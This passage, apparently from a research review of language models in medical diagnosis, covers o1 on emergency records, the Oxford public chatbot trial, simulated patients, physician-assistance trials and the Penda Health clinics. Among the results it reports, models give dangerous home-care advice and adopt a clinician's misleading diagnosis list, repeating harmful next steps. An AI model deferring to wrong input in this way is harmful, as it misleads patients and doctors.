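Panthagani's second objection is more serious, since it would apply even if the study had tested a hundred emergency doctors. An emergency doctor's first aim is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. A doctor who can list only five possible diagnoses for chest pain will include a heart attack ahead of heartburn, even if heartburn is more likely, and will lose marks if the patient turns out to have heartburn. Panthagani would rather know how often the model misses a deadly condition. Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. They call the experiment a proof of concept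 and say that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* measured dangerous misses by both models and doctors. Four emergency physicians in China missed 33.6% of the dangerous diagnoses overall, with individual rates from 25.6% to 50.0%. They were working in an unfamiliar system, so these rates may overstate what they would miss at work. But the wide range among four doctors in the same specialty is another reason not to rely on a comparison with two.

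All the patients came from one hospital, and the authors acknowledge that performance may vary with the hospital and the patients. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the paper has no analysis of where the model fails or for whom. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English, which an average of 67% would not show. Rodman told Michigan Public that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

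The experiment used only text, whereas emergency doctors can also see that a patient is struggling to breathe and look at the scan itself. Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse, who wrote a commentary for the same journal, argue in Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026) that accuracy on text cases doesn't make a system safe for patients. The study's authors agree about the limitation. Arjun Manrai, another senior author of the study, told Harvard Magazine that the team is running parallel studies with images and seeing rapid improvement. Rodman replied to Narang that the study makes the narrower claim that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data. He added that using the models may still make no difference to care.

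The emergency experiment also did not measure unnecessary testing, because the model was asked only for diagnoses. *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* (Ticong, 2026) quotes Peter Brodeur, one of the study's first authors, warning that a model "might get the top diagnosis right but also suggest unnecessary testing". Angelo restated this as a general tendency of AI, which the emergency results can neither support nor refute. A hint of the problem appears elsewhere in the work, where o1-preview proposed 20 investigations for one of the journal's conference cases and left out the blood ammonia test that the doctors had used.

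### Whether an old success sets a minimum for newer models

Successes seem to stay current longer than failures, because a newer model may well pass a test that an older one failed. If o1 could do this with emergency records, a more capable model from 2026 should do at least as well. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to match or improve on their results, and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that each generation of frontier models outperforms the last.

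The study showed that a language model can produce good lists of diagnoses from real triage notes, and that finding holds whatever models are released later. The claim that a particular newer model will do the same is a prediction, and the scores in *KlinikeBench* show how it could be wrong. That test did not include o1, but it compared older and newer models on the same tasks.

| Model | Correct diagnosis (%) | Necessary questions asked (%) | Whole task completed (%) |
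|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.4 | 79.5 | 3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.2 | 90.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4 | 88.0 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 | 85.5 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7 | 84.4 | 28.8 |

The diagnostic results support the prediction. Each newer Claude Opus model did at least as well as the one before, GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of them did far better than GPT-4o. But Claude Opus 5.5 asked fewer of the necessary questions than Claude Opus 5 did, so the Boston result is a better guide to how newer models will diagnose from a finished record than to how they will interview a patient.

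A newer model may also be smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, came out more than a year after GPT-4o but asked fewer of the necessary questions. A hospital that chose a small model to save money couldn't assume it would match o1 just because it was newer. Configuration also matters, because o1 always reasons before it answers and some newer models can run without reasoning.

Even where the prediction is sound, the minimum is lower than the headline figure of 67%. That figure is an estimate, and the interval for o1's result at triage starts at 56%. It also applies to patients like those in Boston. o1 itself might have done worse at a hospital with different patients or shorter notes.

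A newer model can have a higher average score and still be wrong about some patients the older one got right. On the 70 conference cases that both models attempted, o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on 17 and worse on five. A hospital that replaced o1 with a stronger model could likewise diagnose more accurately overall and still miss a dangerous illness that o1 would have caught. To find such cases, the hospital would have to run both models on the same records and look at the patients on whom they disagreed.

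## Members of the public using chatbots in the Oxford trial

In Boston, o1 worked from notes that nurses and doctors had written. People at home have to decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the reply. An Oxford-led team (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. People who used a chatbot named a relevant condition less often than those who used their usual sources, although the same chatbots nearly always named one when given the full case.

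### Ten scenarios and four groups

The trial ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online platform and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold, hay fever and tinnitus to pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Each also included details of the person's life and medical history unrelated to the illness, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

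Participants chose which health service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it named any condition on their combined list.

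The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers, with at most two from any one person.

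GPT-4o was three months old when the trial began and about 21 months old when *Nature Medicine* published the article on 9 February 2026, nearly 16 months after the last participant finished.

### Models alone and people with models

The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario 60 times, with no participant in between.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
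|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | no significant difference from people using models |

The control group's 48% is calculated from the odds ratio in the article. The odds that a control participant named a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of a chatbot user (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 34.5% of the chatbot users' answers were right, their odds were 0.345/0.655, or 0.53. The control group's odds would then be 1.76 × 0.53, or 0.93, which corresponds to 48%.

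The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions. About 43% of all answers on which service to use were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The drop from about 95% for models working alone to under 35% for participants using them probably overstates how much accuracy was lost. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so their score is close to top-1 accuracy. A model working alone could list several conditions and was marked correct if any of them matched, as in a top-k score. The comparison between chatbot users and the control group is fairer because both groups answered the same question in the same way.

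### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions. GPT-4o mentioned at least one in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of 69%. The share with a relevant condition therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full text and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

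The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also misinterpreted users' messages. Two replies focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two other conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

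Two people with the haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, though the researchers present the replies as inconsistent responses to very similar messages. The first reply was still dangerous, and a question about how the headache began might have prevented it.

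Missing symptoms are less likely to explain failures at the second step, because the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. If they had listed every suggestion, they would have scored about 69%, twice what they achieved.

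*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) also found that laypeople had trouble judging chatbot answers. Five physicians saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians had rated them as more accurate and complete. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence.

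### Would a newer model close the gap?

A newer model might ask about symptoms people leave out, misread their messages less often and explain more clearly which condition is most likely. Bean and colleagues accept that their results are only a lower bound on performance, and that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks. They doubt that better benchmark scores will necessarily help real users.

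Their doubt rests on the interaction between person and chatbot. They think people don't know which symptoms matter or which suggestion to believe, and that a model with more medical knowledge doesn't change that. The trial offers some support for this view. Llama 3 did best when tested without users, yet it mentioned a relevant condition in fewer conversations than Command R+, which did worst without users, though the difference in conversations could be due to chance. In some studies, doctors have also gained little from using a chatbot.

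These figures allow a rough estimate of what better questions from the chatbot could achieve. Participants' final answers were right at most half as often as the models' suggestions (34.5% against 69%). If a newer model asked good enough questions to mention a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but people still kept only half of the right answers, they would score about 48%, roughly level with the control group. To do better than a search engine, the model would also have to help people recognise the right suggestion. Newer models may do this, but a trial of GPT-4o can't show whether they do.

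A better model has more room to improve the choice of service. The three models chose correctly only 56% of the time even when given the full text, so much of the poor result came from their own triage errors.

These results don't support a general verdict on chatbots in 2026, because the trial tested models that were among the leading ones in 2024. Yet Bean and colleagues write on their project page that "chatbots still make terrible doctors", and the University of Oxford (2026) quotes Bean as saying that interaction with people is a challenge "even for top LLMs". GPT-5.2 had been out for about two months by the time of the university's announcement.

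### Newer models with real symptoms

No one seems to have published a rerun of the ten scenarios with people and a newer model. Other researchers could run one because the scenarios are public, although that also means they may be in newer models' training data. Ideally, the researchers would assign some participants to GPT-4o again, to separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of recruiting different people. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o in January 2027, so there is little time to do this.

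The closest study to a rerun of the Oxford trial is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a Gemini chatbot. The users described their own symptoms. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash without special instructions, let the user lead the conversation. The other four had instructions to interview the user, either with the standard questions that doctors learn or with questions the model chose.

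All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average. The chatbot's list of five conditions included the user's diagnosis in 77.5% of cases when it asked the standard questions and in 72.1% when it asked its own, but this difference was not significant. So instructing the chatbot to interview users improved accuracy, and the exact questions may matter less.

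Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it, so their results bear only on the first step at which accuracy was lost in the Oxford trial. They checked the list against the diagnosis that users said a health professional had given them, and only 1,228 users (9%) reported a usable one. Some of these users already had their diagnosis when they chatted, which may have helped them describe their symptoms.

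Patients at a primary care clinic of the Boston hospital where o1 was tested also gave useful information to a chatbot that interviewed them. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients chat with AMIE, a Google system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, before an appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. But clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and a physician watched every chat and discussed it with the patient afterwards. The study therefore doesn't show what patients would have done with AMIE's list on their own.

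Ordinary chatbots may not interview people unless told to. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent scripted messages from four imaginary patients to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 28 July 2026. One patient's first message was "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In later messages, the patient mentioned having diabetes and skipping an insulin dose, a potentially fatal combination.

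| First reply | No special instruction | Told to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The 2026 models' replies usually included questions, but often alongside advice, so a patient who stopped reading at the advice would never answer the questions. Without the instruction, none of the three models' first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about chronic illness or medicines, and only one did with it. The test used only four cases and no real users, so these counts can't be treated as rates for the public.

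In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people ask chatbots their own health questions. The participants preferred a version of Gemini trained to ask for context first over the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers measured satisfaction, not accuracy.

### Information gathering without human patients

Researchers can test part of the interaction more cheaply by having a program supply the patient's information. CRAFT-MD, a framework that Johri and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, has one language model play the patient while another asks questions and makes a diagnosis. The models they tested, GPT-4 and older or smaller ones, generally diagnosed less accurately in conversation than from the complete written case. That result is now as dated as the Oxford trial's, but it shows that a model can lose information even with a cooperative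 patient.

More recent models still stop requesting information too early. The July 2026 study *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds, and the models had to request each fact. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall. On average, the models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and only 26% in the third. Newer models tended to score higher, with release date accounting for about a quarter of the variation in scores (correlation 0.51). No layperson took part, so the failure to request information came from the models alone, and better models could reduce it.

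Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested even newer models in September's Polish consultation study, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*. The study used 150 invented primary care cases, with OpenAI's o3 playing the patient. Each consultation opened with a complaint of one or two sentences, and the doctor or model had to ask for the rest.

| | Main diagnosis correct |
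|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% |
| Eight physicians | 57.0% |

Doctorina is a commercial product for patients, and six of the nine authors, including a co-founder, have ties to it. The graders could see which answers were Doctorina's. The researchers ran the product four times, excluded two runs because they came from a different version of the software, and took their main result from whichever of the other two had fewer technical failures. In the run they didn't use for the main result, Doctorina also scored higher than the physicians, by 24 points. Its lead over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could easily be due to chance.

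The results for the four general models are better evidence of whether newer chatbots can gather information, because the researchers were not promoting any of these models. All four scored above the physicians, who each worked through 30 text consultations in a session of about six hours. But the comparison is rough, because a separate panel graded the models more than two months later. The researchers told the models only to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient, which made them the interviewers. Few people asking about a symptom would think to give a chatbot that role.

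### Why simulated patients may not stand in for people

Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients behave like real participants by repeating their Oxford trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants, using a prompt adapted from CRAFT-MD. The simulated patients consulted the same three models and then answered the same two questions. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, compared with under 34.5% for people, and chose the right service in 57.3%, compared with under 44.2% for people.

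Simulated users' scores also did not show which scenarios people would find hard, so researchers cannot correct for their better results by subtracting a constant amount. For each model, the researchers fitted a line to the two groups' scores on the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored ten points higher on a scenario, people also scored ten points higher. The slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service. The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios, but none of the margins reached 1.

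Simulated users also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten users chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one.

Simulated patients may get different results partly because they have the whole case in their prompt, whereas a person has to remember the details and choose which to mention. The Polish study also told its simulator to answer truthfully and keep to the facts of the case. If a model asked the woman with the headache about jaw pain, a simulator would find "jaw aches when she chews" in its prompt and report it. The woman herself might say no because she had put the ache down to her teeth, and might not mention her brief loss of sight because it had passed. GPT-4o could also use medical knowledge from its training to choose among another model's suggestions, even when told it has no such knowledge.

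Doctorina may have had a further advantage because the part that questioned the patient ran on o3, which also simulated the patient. A model might interpret wording from another copy of itself unusually well, though the study didn't test this.

The Oxford participants were not real patients. They read about a pain instead of feeling it, so they could not truthfully answer a question that the scenario didn't cover. Real patients might give a chatbot better information, or worse information if they were frightened or very ill.

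The finding about simulators also depends on the model version, because a newer model might imitate laypeople better than GPT-4o did, especially if researchers trained it on the trial's public conversations. Researchers would still have to check the simulator against real people whenever they tested a new chatbot, because people may respond differently to a chatbot that asks more questions or writes longer replies.

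## Trials of doctors working with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found little sign that GPT-4 helped doctors, although they know which symptoms matter and so might be expected to gain more from a chatbot than the members of the public in the Oxford trial. In the study, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, such as Google and UpToDate, and the rest had only the usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

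The physicians took part in November and December 2023, about eight months after GPT-4's release. The article appeared in October 2024, more than 19 months after the release.

### What the score measured

The cases came from real patients and had never been public. The physician filled in a grid for each case, and two graders marked it out of 19 without knowing which group the physician was in.

| Part of the grid | Points |
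|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps, such as tests | 2 |

The grid rewards sound reasoning over a lucky guess, but it doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy. Suppose a physician lists giant cell arteritis, migraine and a jaw disorder for the woman with the headache, gives all the evidence correctly, proposes the right tests and then wrongly settles on migraine. If the graders consider migraine plausible, the physician loses one point and scores 95%. A colleague who names giant cell arteritis and the right tests but leaves the evidence boxes empty scores 7 out of 19, or 37%. The grid therefore favours anyone who fills in every box, which is easier for a chatbot than for a physician who spends about nine minutes on each case.

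On the final diagnosis alone, the physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.0. The main result was also uncertain, with an adjusted difference in scores of 2 percentage points and an interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

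### Why GPT-4's own score was not a randomised result

Random assignment made access to GPT-4 the only systematic difference between the two groups of physicians. GPT-4 alone was not one of the randomized groups. A researcher entered the six cases three times, using a prompt the team had refined beforehand, and the graders marked these answers along with the physicians'. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points.

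The physicians and GPT-4 worked on the same cases and were marked the same way, so the trial is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 was good at the task. It doesn't show why the physicians who used GPT-4 did so much worse than GPT-4 alone. They wrote their own prompts, which may have led to poorer answers. They may also have rejected good answers, or lacked the time to copy all the evidence into the grid. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write prompts or building good prompts into the software, but their trial didn't test either.

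### The same cases with a set workflow

A year later, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same six cases and scoring to test a more structured way of working. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 physicians pasted the cases into a customised GPT-4 with instructions to analyse each case independently, compare its conclusions with the physician's and comment on any disagreements. One group consulted it from the start. The other answered first with conventional sources, then consulted it and could revise their answers.

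The physicians scored 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they consulted it second, compared with a baseline of 75%. The AI working alone scored 87% in the paper's results section and 90% in its summary, and it was not significantly better than either group. Goh and colleagues had found a large gap between GPT-4 and the physicians using it, but the gap was much smaller in this study.

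The baseline is weaker than a separate control group because it is the second group's own first answers. The rise from 75% to 82% could partly come from looking at each case twice. The 10-point difference between the first group and the baseline is between different physicians, whom the researchers assigned at random by session. But the baseline physicians knew they could later revise their answers and may have tried less hard the first time. Still, their 75% is very close to the 74% in the earlier trial.

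### Treatment decisions, trained doctors and specialised models

GPT-4 also seems to have helped more with some tasks than with others. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomised 92 physicians between November 2023 and April 2024 and asked them what to do next for the patients in five cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that covers both trials. The interval overlaps with that of the diagnosis trial, so the difference in benefit could be due to chance.

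The largest gain came from a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025, described in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. According to the trial's registration (Akhtar, 2025, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*), all the doctors first completed at least ten hours of training on GPT-4o, including how to write prompts and evaluate its output. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial, reports that the 58 participants scored 71% on average with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources.

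The trial in Pakistan can't show how much training helps, because both groups received it. Measuring that would require some doctors to use GPT-4o without training. The doctors in Pakistan also had more room to improve than those in the American trial. Without GPT-4o, doctors scored 43% in Pakistan and 74% in the American trial.

A specialised model can also make doctors much more accurate on the kind of case it was trained on. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomised 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose five rare-disease cases with either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR, a model they had trained on about 154,000 real and synthetic rare-disease cases. Among the 76 physicians who finished, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with RaDaR.

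A chatbot can raise doctors' average accuracy while leading them to abandon some right answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) counted these cases in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six doctors in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, saw the answer and sources from CORA, a tool running on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no control group, so some of the corrections might have come from a second look at the question.

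The sources made bad advice more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA, and in 2 of 25 cases if they saw no such support.

### Diagnostic errors and patient outcomes at Penda Health

Written cases can't show whether patients do better. Evidence on that comes mainly from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while the officer types notes. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

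Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Half of the clinical officers at each clinic, chosen at random, had an AI tool. Physicians who didn't know which officers had it then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March onwards, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it (95% interval 7% to 24%). About 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35% without it, or one fewer error for every 18 visits.

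In February, with the same model, the reduction had been only 6.4%, and the interval included zero. Penda then made the tool faster, began coaching the officers, and started showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. A newer model can't explain the larger benefit, but chance still could, because the intervals for the two periods overlap.

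The raters saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write more could make a visit look better than it was. They also often disagreed about whether a note contained a diagnostic error (kappa of 0.23). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the other patients said they weren't feeling better. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients for this follow-up.

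*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a trial that followed patients more closely. It ran at 16 clinics from April to July 2025, again with GPT-4o. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

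| | With AI Consult | Without | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |

The tool improved the recorded diagnoses, but the trial found no significant effect on treatment failure. The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the control group, but the odds ratio of 0.77 indicates lower odds of failure with the tool because the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer. Patients were unevenly spread between the groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

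Better diagnosis might have had an effect too small for this trial to detect. If every treatment failure came from a wrong diagnosis and the tool prevented 16% of them, as in the earlier study, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, or roughly three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The researchers had planned for a fall from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer per 1,000. They report that a trial of rarer outcomes such as death and hospital admission could need more than 100,000 patients.

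Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Missing the defect might not have caused a treatment failure within 14 days.

Officers often did not follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel considered most of their decisions unjustified. A more accurate model would not solve this problem by itself.

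### How a doctor's opinion changes the model's answer

Doctors can also influence the model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the customised GPT-4 was supposed to analyse each case independently, but transcripts suggested that it drew on the physician's answers.

Lopez and colleagues measured this effect in March 2026 with the 61 journal conferences they had used to test models alone. They ran 21 variants of eight models, which differed mainly in how much reasoning they allowed. Each model received the case alone, then with an expert's list of diagnoses that included the right one, and separately with a plausible list that left it out. They instructed the models to analyse the case independently every time.

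With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 variants improved. Part of this gain must come from repetition, since a model that copied the expert's list would be right every time. The misleading list lowered the figure by 5.4 points on average, and the fall was significant for 14 variants.

| Model | Change with the misleading list (percentage points) |
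|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 |

The misleading input also included harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at their high reasoning settings. In the three models the researchers tested this on, telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of the expert's list. A doctor who wants a second opinion could tell the model she is unsure, or ask for the model's answer before giving her own.

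No doctors took part in these simulations, so they show only how the models respond to a doctor. The CORA study tested the influence of a model's answers on doctors. In a real consultation, the doctor's first guess could shape the model's answer, which could then reassure the doctor.

### Whether newer models help doctors more

| Study | Model | Who used it | Task | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
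| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 US physicians | Six diagnostic cases | +2 points, not significant |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | GPT-4 | 92 physicians | Five treatment and testing cases | +6.5 points |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 70 US physicians | Goh's six cases, set workflow | +7 to +10 points |
| LUMS | GPT-4o | 58 trained doctors in Pakistan | Diagnostic reasoning | +28 points |
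| Chen and colleagues | RaDaR | 76 physicians | Five rare-disease cases | +21 points |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 46 doctors in dermatology | Multiple-choice questions, not randomised | +12 points |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | 106 Kenyan clinicians | Real visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 103 Kenyan clinical officers | Real visits | No significant change in treatment failure |

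The later studies generally report larger gains on written cases, but they don't show whether newer models are the reason. The trial by Goh and colleagues used GPT-4 and the LUMS trial used GPT-4o, but the trials also differed in country, the doctors' training and how well the doctors did without help. None of these studies randomised doctors to an older or a newer model while keeping everything else the same.

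The evidence for workflow is somewhat better, because Everett and colleagues reused the cases and the scoring, and both studies used a model labelled GPT-4. But the doctors and the controls differed, and the model version may have differed too.

A newer model had little room to improve on GPT-4 in those six cases. GPT-4 alone scored near the maximum, and o1-preview scored only slightly higher on the same cases in the study by Brodeur and colleagues. The physicians who used GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone, so their main problem was making use of the model they had.

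The five cases about treatment and testing left much more room for improvement, since o1-preview scored more than twice as high on them as GPT-4. Doctors using a newer model would get far better advice on such decisions, and if they followed it, they could gain much more than 6.5 points.

A workflow that helps with one model may help less with a better one. When Chanda and colleagues tested CORA's search for sources with different models and no doctors, it raised accuracy on exam-style questions by 8.6 points for Gemma 3, a weaker model from Google, but by only 0.3 points for GPT-5. The simulations by Lopez and colleagues are the best evidence that the choice of model matters when a doctor and a chatbot work together, because they changed the model while keeping the cases and the doctor's input fixed. They suggest that a doctor whose first idea is wrong would be safer with Gemini 3 Pro than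 with GPT-4o, but they don't show how much her own diagnosis would improve.

### Should researchers still compare models with doctors?

In *Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans* (May 2025), McCullum, Agassi and colleagues argued that studies of models and doctors working together should mostly replace contests between them. They found 1,567 studies that compared language models with human experts. Developers had already discontinued 54% of the models identified in these studies. They write that a paper that finds humans superior "may be incorrect once published". In a sample of 59 studies, half had used two experts or fewer. They want randomised trials to test how a model should fit into care and whether it works equally well for all patients, and would keep contests for situations where no other kind of study is suitable.

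The criticism of tiny expert groups is sound, but a study comparing a chatbot with doctors can use more doctors. Trials of doctors working with a chatbot also go out of date as models improve. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" because newer models will probably perform better. Repeating their trial would mean recruiting thousands of patients again, whereas testing o1-preview on Goh's six cases required no new doctors.

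*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* argues for comparing the AI alone, people alone and people with AI. It cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. But on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

A trial can't detect that loss unless it also tests the model alone. Without GPT-4's own score, Goh and colleagues' result would have looked like evidence that GPT-4 had little to offer on those cases. The score makes it more likely that GPT-4 had useful answers and the physicians didn't benefit from them, which calls for a different remedy. The comparison also tests the common assumption that a doctor's review makes a model's answer safer. In the CORA study, doctors who had been right at first accepted 17 of the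 tool's 48 wrong answers.

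## The dispute over ChatGPT Health and emergency triage

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and ask about their health. Two days later, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing how urgently it advised people to seek care. *Nature Medicine* published their article, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, on 23 February. Its best-known result is that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in 51.6% of emergencies. In March, Australian researchers argued that the test's format caused the failures, rather than the models' ability. They have since narrowed that claim because their own larger experiment didn't support it.

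### Where the 51.6% comes from

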